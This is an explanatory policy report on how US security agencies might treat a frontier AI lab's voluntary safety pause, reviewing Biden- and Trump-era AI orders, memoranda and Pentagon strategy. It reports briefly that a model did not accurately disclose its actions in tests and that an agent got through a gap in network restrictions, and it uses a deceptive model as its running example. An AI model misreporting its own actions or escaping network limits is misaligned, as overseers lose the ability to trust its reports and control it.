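# US National-Security Agencies and a Pause in Frontier AI Development, 2023 to 2026

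## What a safety pause is and how the government could respond

A voluntary safety pause is a company's decision, not required by law, to stop some of its AI work because it judges that work unsafe. The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab did so. By 2026, several of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) had become suppliers to the US military, and OpenAI had begun to pause some of its work on its own initiative.

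No American security agency has said publicly whether the government would let a company stop work on its most capable models for safety reasons, press it to resume, or force it to.

For example, an American lab might halt training of its next model because testers find signs of deception, with the model's reports about its own work not matching what it did. The lab would go on serving its current model to customers, including the Pentagon. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model had not accurately disclosed its actions in some tests.

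### Four things a lab can stop

The lab in the example has paused training, which means it has stopped building a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. The Pentagon loses nothing that day, and any later loss depends on how long the pause lasts and who else keeps going. The open letter was about training too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not mean systems already on the market, and argues that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, disagreed. He told a conference on 24 May 2023 that a pause risked ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia, according to Demarest's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). Both were discussing a pause by every leading developer, though. When one lab stops and its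 American competitors carry on, the country's lead may hardly change, and the government can buy its next model elsewhere.

If the testers instead find the deception after training, and the lab decides not to ship the model, that is a release hold. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case. The government then goes without a capability that already exists, which is a greater loss than going without one that might have existed next year. The agencies may also worry that a foreign intelligence service could steal the held model. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, a "separate national security moment", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon still barred Anthropic's products from its own work.

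A service withdrawal, which means switching off a model that customers already use, would cause immediate harm. The example would become a service withdrawal if the lab's engineers traced the deception to something the current model shares. Up to 2 million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Replacing a model inside classified systems takes months. The department broke with Anthropic around the start of March 2026, and officials fast-tracked the move of its classified work to other models, but in September it was still only "poised" to finish by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

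The last kind is a use restriction, where the company keeps the model in service but bars customers from using it for certain purposes. Our lab might decide that a model of doubtful honesty should not choose targets without a human check. The government keeps the capability but loses some control over it, and officials have strongly objected to that. Michael said in March 2026 that contracts signed under President Biden contained dozens of such restrictions, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He feared that if an operator broke the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation." In other words, he saw every use restriction as a possible service withdrawal at a time the company chose.

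Some decisions do not fit a single category. In the same month that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable systems with access to outside tools, after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Such a stop is more than a training pause only if any customer relied on the systems. In March 2026, OpenAI decided not to supply the NSA "for now", as The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* described. That decision is closest to a use restriction, but it excluded a class of customer, whereas a use restriction normally excludes a purpose. OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of legal but novel kinds of surveillance, and nobody at the company had claimed that the model was misbehaving.

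### Tolerate, press, override

Officials can tolerate a pause by leaving it alone, whether or not they approve of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, expressed this kind of tolerance in a hostile post in September 2026. He accused the heads of the labs of seeking rules that would shut out newer rivals, but he also told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported.

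The government presses a company when it penalizes the pause without compelling any work. It might cancel contracts or issue a supply chain risk designation, a Pentagon finding that a supplier's products endanger military systems, which bars those products from defense work. Threats also count as pressing. Michael vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. An official who threatens a legal order to win a concession but never issues it has pressed the company, not overridden it.

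Overriding a pause means legally compelling the company to resume. The first statute to be considered would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. In the running example, the government could order the lab to keep running its current model, which it is already doing, or to resume training. An order to resume training would require researchers to build something they believe will deceive its users, and the government would depend on their skill and good faith to get anything useful out of it.

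A fourth possibility is that the government itself orders the pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk. A government-ordered pause matters to the example because security agencies that share the lab's alarm might want training to stay stopped even after the lab wants to resume.

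### Who the security agencies are

"The government" covers several offices with different interests. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the largest buyer among them. It wants to use the best commercial models on its classified networks for any lawful purpose, and it wants no supplier to be able to interrupt a mission. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to that end with seven companies, The Straits Times reported. In September 2026 its chief digital official, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon therefore views any pause both as a customer concerned about the current model and as a competitor concerned about the next one, and these interests may conflict.

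The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. It could use a model that is good at finding software flaws, but it also needs to understand the danger of such models before adversaries get one. US intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of these risks, according to Washington Post reporting in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

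The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the work of the US intelligence agencies, oversees their budget program and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, took the post on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Two months later Trump also made him head of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Clayton wants the United States to be first in AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause "a good strategy". In October he called for a system through which labs would report incidents promptly, to keep the government informed without "holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI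 Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

In the White House, the National Security Council staff coordinate the departments on security questions, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research. The science office's director, Michael Kratsios, told Fox News in September 2026 that a company that believes its own technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese account of an American report. The new task force joined them in October, with Kratsios as a vice chair and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member. Its charter leaves industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to officials cited by the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

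The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is not a security agency, but it tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, and the security agencies can use the results. In the running example, it would be the natural office to check whether the lab's evidence of deception is sound, so its independence matters. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then apparently renamed CAISSI to fit the president's vocabulary, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they do, the people judging the lab's evidence will answer to the people deciding how to respond to its pause.

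### Why the evidence is indirect

An agency has little reason to announce in advance how it would treat a pause. Promising to tolerate one would give away leverage, and threatening to override one would invite a lawsuit. The administration is also still working out its position. The task force has 120 days from 4 October 2026 to report on what the federal government's role should be, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Until then, the government's likely response has to be inferred from five kinds of evidence, all produced for other purposes.

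Policy documents such as Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI and Trump's AI Action Plan commit officials to priorities before any particular dispute begins, but they are poor guides to cases the drafters did not have in mind. The aim of staying ahead of China, for example, is equally consistent with forcing a paused lab to resume work and with giving its contracts to a competitor.

Contracts set out what a company owes, so they bear directly on service withdrawals and use restrictions. They probably matter much less for training, because the military mostly pays for access to existing models. Outsiders also depend on what the parties choose to disclose about the terms, and those accounts can differ. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the department had accepted restrictions similar to Anthropic's, according to iTnews. But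 The Hans India reported that both parties maintained that the military could use the systems for "all lawful purposes".

Coercive acts are better evidence of the government's resolve than speeches, because the government has to give something up to carry them out. But a penalty for one kind of conduct may not predict the response to another. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to lift restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which does not mean he would punish a halt in training. A penalty can also be the first move in a negotiation. By late April, Trump was saying that Anthropic was "shaping up".

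Public statements show what officials want on the record, and they are easy to misread because "pause" has several meanings. When Sherman said "No" in 2023, he went on to name the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so he was at least partly refusing to pause the government's own work. Clayton objected to a pause as national strategy. Neither man was asked about one company pausing on its own. Michael came closer to addressing that case on 16 September 2026, when he suggested that companies could voluntarily pause certain work while they studied the risks, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

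The closest thing to direct evidence is how officials behave during a real pause, but there is little of it. OpenAI said on 25 September 2026 that it would pause training, and four days later its president, Greg Brockman, signed a safety accord at the White House. The government appears to have tolerated the pause. But a brief pause at one company is a weak test, and officials can apply pressure privately. The White House was already working with AI firms on unpublished safety measures that August, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

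### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a six-month training pause.
- 24 October 2024: President Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- Around 1 March 2026: Trump bans Anthropic from government business, and Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with seven companies for its classified networks and leaves Anthropic out.
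- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls on leading labs to slow down together, and Trump rejects the idea within days.
- 25 to 28 September 2026: OpenAI says that it will pause training of its latest models, then shelves GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September 2026: Trump vows never to "stifle" AI, as Boston 25 News' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported. The same day six technology executives sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarized.
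- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton.
- 3 December 2026: Members of the task force meet representatives of the accord's signatories, and the companies agree to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) relayed.

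## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and Biden-era policy

President Biden's White House set out its policy on frontier AI and security mainly in an executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum a year later. President Trump has since rescinded both. They are still useful evidence because Biden's officials wanted both to stay ahead of China and to guard against dangerous models, and a safety pause would bring those aims into conflict under any administration.

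### What the 2023 order let the government see

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provisions applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" (Federal Register, 2023). The lab's deceptive model in the running example could well have met this definition.

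Citing the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from these developers. They had to disclose:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it) and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

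Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

If our lab had stopped training under this order, the government would probably have known, because Commerce would have received the lab's test results and any change to its training plans. But the reporting section gave Commerce no power to stop or restart a training run. An official who wanted the lab to resume training could have cited the section's stated purpose, to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The lab could have answered that a deceptive model is neither safe nor reliable.

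In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, that would have added the reporting duty to its existing rules on industrial surveys. Companies would have filed quarterly reports and answered the bureau's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The government was therefore using the Defense Production Act to collect information. Even this use of the Act drew an objection from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, which argued that Biden lacked the statutory authority for parts of his executive order because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. How far the Act can compel work is a separate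 legal question, but ordering a company to resume training would go much further than requiring reports.

### Who has to move at "responsible speed"

The 2023 order also required the White House to write a memorandum on AI and national security, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. The three objectives of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, are for the United States to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to help build a stable international framework for governing AI.

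The passage most relevant to a pause is in the memorandum's opening section, which warns that the US government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act with "responsible speed", and that giving up the country's technological edge would "greatly harm" national security. The warning is about the speed of the government, not of AI companies, in using AI for its security work and ensuring that American AI is safe. A lab that stopped training its next model would not be failing at either task, although it might leave the government with less AI to use later.

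The memorandum's passages on keeping the US lead in AI deal more directly with the labs' own work. It said that America's competitive edge "will be at risk" without government efforts to promote and secure AI progress at home, and that rivals might soon spend more than American developers could match unaided. It directed agencies to help by speeding up visas for foreign experts, streamlining permits for data centers and power lines, funding research and encouraging private investment. It also told them to consider whether they needed new legal powers, but only to facilitate investment. It did not direct anyone to compel a company to build a model.

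The memorandum does not mention a developer that stops voluntarily, and its drafters do not seem to have had one in mind. They wrote that the forces behind recent progress, including industry's growing willingness to invest, showed "little sign of abating". A classified annex could cover the case, but officials said that it dealt primarily with threats from adversaries. The general provisions also preserve every agency's existing legal authority, so the memorandum did not change whatever power the government had to compel a company.

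### A dangerous finding goes back to the developer

Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute became the government's main point of contact with AI developers for safety testing. Biden gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that did these things. The NSA was to develop classified tests for hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

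The institute could test only the models companies chose to hand over. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held on the eve of the memorandum's release, a senior official said the memorandum served as the institute's "formal charter" and that the institute already had voluntary agreements with companies to test models before release.

If the AI Safety Institute tested a developer's finished model and found that someone could use it to do significant harm to the public, it would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The memorandum left the response to the developer, with no deadline for a reply and no penalty for ignoring the advice. The White House would also learn of the finding, because the institute had to share test feedback with the national security adviser and report to the president every year on whether it had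 thought mitigation necessary and whether the mitigation had worked.

Nuclear risk was a partial exception. The Energy Department had to recommend to the president whether corrective action was necessary, including steps to protect restricted nuclear data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A lab whose model revealed such data might have faced mandatory measures rather than advice.

The institute's job also did not extend to the government's own purchases. The agency that wanted a model judged whether it was fit for military or intelligence use. In the example, the institute could therefore have advised the lab on the model's danger to the public while the Pentagon decided for itself whether a model of doubtful honesty was good enough for its purposes. If the Pentagon had decided that it was, the lab would have been more cautious than the Pentagon, and no official body was assigned to settle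 the disagreement.

### Keeping a held model from being stolen

The memorandum made it policy to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, with government assistance where necessary. Within 90 days, White House and intelligence staff were to review the country's intelligence priorities to better identify threats to the AI industry. Within 180 days, the intelligence agencies were to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The memorandum classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", a term for information that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to recreate or use.

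The Biden policy is most relevant to a release hold, because the weights of the held model stay on the lab's servers. The policy would have given the security agencies a reason to work closely with the lab, by sharing threat intelligence and helping to secure its systems. An official who feared that a rival state would steal and use the idle model could ask for government access to it while it stayed off the public market, which would let the company keep its hold.

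### Limits on the government's own use

On the same day, the White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion set of rules for agencies that use AI in national security systems. Its scope note excludes regulatory actions on "non-agency uses of AI". The rules therefore governed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as users of AI and did not restrict how fast companies could develop it.

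Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Other uses were allowed under certain conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and under the oversight of trained staff.

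Agencies could pursue a second category, "high-impact" uses, with safeguards. These included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that could rewrite its own code without human oversight. An existing Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous weapons. Before any high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the benefits and risks in writing, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and make a named person accountable. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

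An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these safeguards for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or privacy, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. The framework provided no waivers for the outright bans. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents regulated sensitive uses without impeding rapid progress in the race with China.

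If the lab traced the deception to something its current model shares, and the Pentagon were using that model to help label people as threats, the framework would have required the Pentagon to reassess the model. The Pentagon might then have stopped using it without a request from the lab. If the same model were only drafting routine memos, the safeguards would have been encouraged but not required. A chief AI officer who thought the work too important to interrupt could also have signed a waiver and kept using a model that its own maker distrusted. The framework has no provision for what happens if the company switches the model off.

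### How Sullivan explained the balance

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to military and intelligence officers at the National Defense University on the day it came out. He said that America's lead was "not guaranteed" and that the government risked squandering that lead if it did not deploy AI faster than its rivals (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

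Sullivan worried mostly about the use of existing models. He said the country could have the best models and still lose to competitors who deployed theirs faster, like a team that kept its best players off the field. By that reasoning, withdrawing existing models from service would have hurt more than a pause in training. Sullivan also wanted the United States to keep leading in development, and he warned that it would fall behind unless it rapidly built more power capacity for data centers. He presented that as a job for government and Congress.

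He also said that leading the world required testing the most advanced systems before companies released them, and he denied that safety would reduce speed. He told the officers that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that people who lack confidence in a system adopt it more slowly. He gave the example of the early railroads, where safety standards enabled trains to run faster. One of the officials on the press call had similarly said that agencies experiment less when nobody has told them what they may legally do.

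This is a reasonable argument about standards, and it would also support a short pause. If a lab needed two months to find out why its model was deceiving people, and the Pentagon could then trust the result, the delay might be worthwhile. But the argument depends on the safety work succeeding. If the lab still could not explain the deception after a year, and a Chinese competitor had caught up in the meantime, speed and safety would conflict. Sullivan did not address that case in his prepared remarks.

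### Is slowing down a security risk?

The memorandum can be read as treating any slowdown as a threat to national security. Its warnings about losing ground support this reading. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took the document as a sign that the administration understood how serious it would be to lose the global AI race. The officials on the press call said that failing to adopt the technology could expose the country to "strategic surprise" by China.

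This reading seems right for a pause by all the leading American labs. Unless China stopped too, such a pause would give up some of the edge that the memorandum called vital. The reading is much weaker for a pause by one lab, since the White House was concerned with the country's AI industry as a whole and wanted more competition within it. But if that lab had the only model with some important ability, the general policy of staying ahead would become an argument against that company's pause.

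On the other reading, the testing system depended on developers being willing to hold back an unsafe model. The institute was to test models before release and pass its findings to the company, but no official had the power to block a release. If the company released the model anyway, the test would have achieved little beyond warning the government in advance. On this view, holding back a release was part of how the Biden policy was supposed to work, and officials could hardly have punished a company for doing so.

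This reading is mostly persuasive, with two qualifications. The memorandum refers to "mitigations", and a developer can often mitigate a risk by adding filters or limiting access and still release the model. Its system is also built around models that are ready to test, so it implies little about a company that stops mid-training.

The press call gives some further support. A reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, so that they would not depend on the whims of chief executives. An official replied that there were proposals in Congress, and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments. In October 2024, the White House was therefore leaving safety decisions to the companies, which fits best with tolerating a single lab's pause. However, the officials were thinking of firms that might do too little about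 safety, and nobody asked about a firm that might do more than the government liked.

### What became of the order and the memorandum

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty and removed one of the two main authorities for Commerce's proposed rule.

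The memorandum formally remained in effect for another sixteen months, but that is weak evidence that the new administration agreed with it. Most of its deadlines fell after Biden left office, as the American Institute of Physics noted at the time, so Trump's officials could decide how much of it to carry out. Even the 90-day review of intelligence priorities was due two days after the inauguration, and the 180-day target for testing two models fell in April 2025. By then the government was moving toward faster adoption. The Office of Management and Budget also replaced the framework's civilian counterpart, the rules for AI in ordinary government work.

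On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it, since NSM-25 created the framework. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems.

Biden's officials had also wanted rapid adoption, so Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) overstated the contrast when it described the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". For a company considering a pause, the bigger change concerns control over models already in service. Trump told the agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify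 it without the government's knowledge and approval. Withdrawing our lab's current model from the Pentagon would conflict with this rule. Repairing the model might too, if the repair changed it enough to count as a material modification.

Trump also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. This puts pressure on companies but does not override a pause. The new memorandum directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", but it does not require any company to train new ones.

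Voluntary testing survived in a narrower form. Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain frontier models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not require licensing and continues a shift from AI safety toward AI security. Coverage depends on a model's cyber abilities, so a model that deceived its users but had weak cyber abilities could fall outside the scheme.

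The agencies would still have their own reason to care about the deception. The same passage of the new memorandum that bars companies from disabling military AI also requires every system the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A lab that had caught its model misreporting its own actions could argue that the model no longer met that standard and that the Pentagon should stop using it, regardless of who could switch it off under the contract.

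## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

On 23 January 2025, three days after he rescinded Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's officials had also wanted the United States to lead, but their first objective was to lead in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump's policy sentence omits that qualifier, but the order's opening sets the condition that AI systems be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to its official text, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

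An official could cite the goal of dominance against almost any slowdown, but Trump's complaint was about government. In December 2025 he described the order as having revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry", in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and, where necessary, suspend or revise it. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving dominance, but he did not direct companies to do anything.

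### Racing and regulation in the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction was signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compared it to the space race and called victory imperative. In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) interprets the plan as treating AI dominance as foundational to American national security.

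Whether a pause would mean losing the race depends on what counts as losing. In the plan's introduction, the winner is whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which is a measure of the whole country's industry. A single lab could stop training for a year without changing it much. But a few pages later, the plan's section on innovation opens by demanding that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world". If the lab in the running example were the national leader, its training pause could leave America without the most powerful systems even while the ecosystem kept growing.

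The Action Plan's passages on regulation all concern limits that governments place on companies. Trump's advisers wanted the private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The plan recommends that agencies repeal rules that hinder AI development, and that federal funders consider a state's AI laws before sending it AI money. It also recommends reviewing every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none advances theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. None of these recommendations would apply to a voluntary pause, which involves no regulator. If anything, the belief that companies should run their research without official interference would make an order to resume hard to justify.

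One sentence in the plan deals directly with a developer's decision about release. The section on open models, whose weights anyone can download, says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This is the best textual support a company could find for holding back a release. The context weakens it somewhat, because the passage explains why the government would encourage open models without requiring them, and is not about safety. Still, the sentence covers whether to release a model as well as how, and it applies to closed models too.

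The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) described the plan's policy goals as nonbinding. An agency that wanted to punish a paused lab would need authority from another source, and a lab could not sue based on the plan's sentence about release.

### What the government wanted from testing

The 2025 AI Action Plan kept the testing of frontier models but made national security its main purpose. It warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose novel risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Because America leads in AI, it said, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers, examine adversaries' models for hidden malicious behavior,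 and work with the security agencies to keep the evaluations up to date.

Under Biden's memorandum, a developer whose model was found to be dangerous received the findings and advice on reducing the risk. The Action Plan has no equivalent step. It encourages agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies, but does not set out what anyone should do if a test shows that an American model is too dangerous to release. The voluntary testing scheme came almost a year later, in June 2026.

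The preview argument applies differently to a pause on release and a pause on training. A lab that withholds a finished model can still give it to CAISI, so the government gets its preview, but a lab that stops training has no new model to share. Officials who rely on American models to learn what is coming from China would then have a reason to want training to continue, ideally in a secure facility with no release planned. The drafters did not make that argument, but it follows fairly directly from their own.

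They also conceded much of the case that a cautious lab would make. In the section on interpretability, control and robustness, they wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. They added that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense or wherever lives are at stake. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, control research tries to keep a model within limits even if it misbehaves, and adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make it fail. The plan recommended:

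- a technology program on all three, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead with CAISI and the National Science Foundation
- priority for the same research in the next national research plan
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities

A lab that had caught its model deceiving people could cite the AI Action Plan's section on interpretability research to the government. The Pentagon could answer that the plan proposes doing this research while adoption goes ahead. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry and aggressive adoption of AI by the armed forces, though it adds that their use must be "secure and reliable". It does not make progress in interpretability a condition for building or using the next model.

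### Could the emergency computing clause reach a paused lab?

Under one recommendation, the Pentagon would prioritize agreements with cloud providers, operators of computing infrastructure and "other relevant private sector entities" to get priority access to their computing resources "in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose was to prepare the department to make full use of the technology during a significant conflict.

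Suppose a war begins two months into our lab's training pause, while many of its chips sit idle. If the lab rents them from a cloud provider that has signed such an agreement, the provider would have to put the Pentagon's needs first, and idle capacity would be the easiest to hand over. If the lab owns its data center, it could have signed an agreement itself, since it could easily count as a relevant private entity. If it owns its chips and has no agreement, it would have no obligation under this recommendation, and the government would have to rely on a statute.

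The Pentagon would not get the half-trained model in any of these cases, because priority access covers only computing hardware. To continue the training run, the department would also need the weights, code, training data and probably the researchers. It could use the chips to run a competitor's model, or more copies of the lab's current model if its contract allowed that. But the lab might then lose the computing power it needed to investigate the deception. The clause is therefore a poor tool for overriding a training pause and could even prolong one.

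The agreements could still be used to press a company. An official negotiating with a paused lab might point out that the government would claim the lab's idle chips first in an emergency. Much would depend on how the agreements define an emergency. Trump declared a "national energy emergency" in peacetime, on his first day in office, and the plan cites that order. The recommendation also mentions a "significant conflict", but only to explain the purpose of the agreements, so the agreements themselves might not require one.

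The AI Action Plan lists the Defense Production Act among the ways to fund new manufacturing technology, but for computing power it recommends agreements instead. That suggests the White House expected companies to cooperate, although signing an agreement in peacetime is partly a way to avoid a legal fight in wartime.

### The Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the goal of dominance into military orders on 9 January 2026. He issued three coordinated memoranda that day and gave a speech on 12 January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main memorandum, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders, directed the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force "across all components, from front to back". Hegseth said this meant redesigning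 the military's work as if current AI had existed when people first organized it.

He chose seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the way. One would build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, would put leading commercial models in front of three million military and civilian staff. He also set deadlines:

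- within 30 days, every service, combatant command and defense agency had to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven
- within 90 days, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, had to set benchmarks for model "objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models
- within 180 days, so by 8 July 2026, the department's acquisition chief had to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services
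- within six months, users had to see first demonstrations of the seven projects

Hegseth also wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and he told the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest ones to reach the force "within 30 days of public release". The 30-day deadline was to be a primary criterion in future purchases.

The deadline runs from a model's public release, so a lab that held back a finished model or stopped training would not breach the rule. But the military would keep buying, and if competitors kept releasing models, a lab in a long pause would be left with the kind of old model Hegseth had ruled out and would lose business even if no official decided to punish it.

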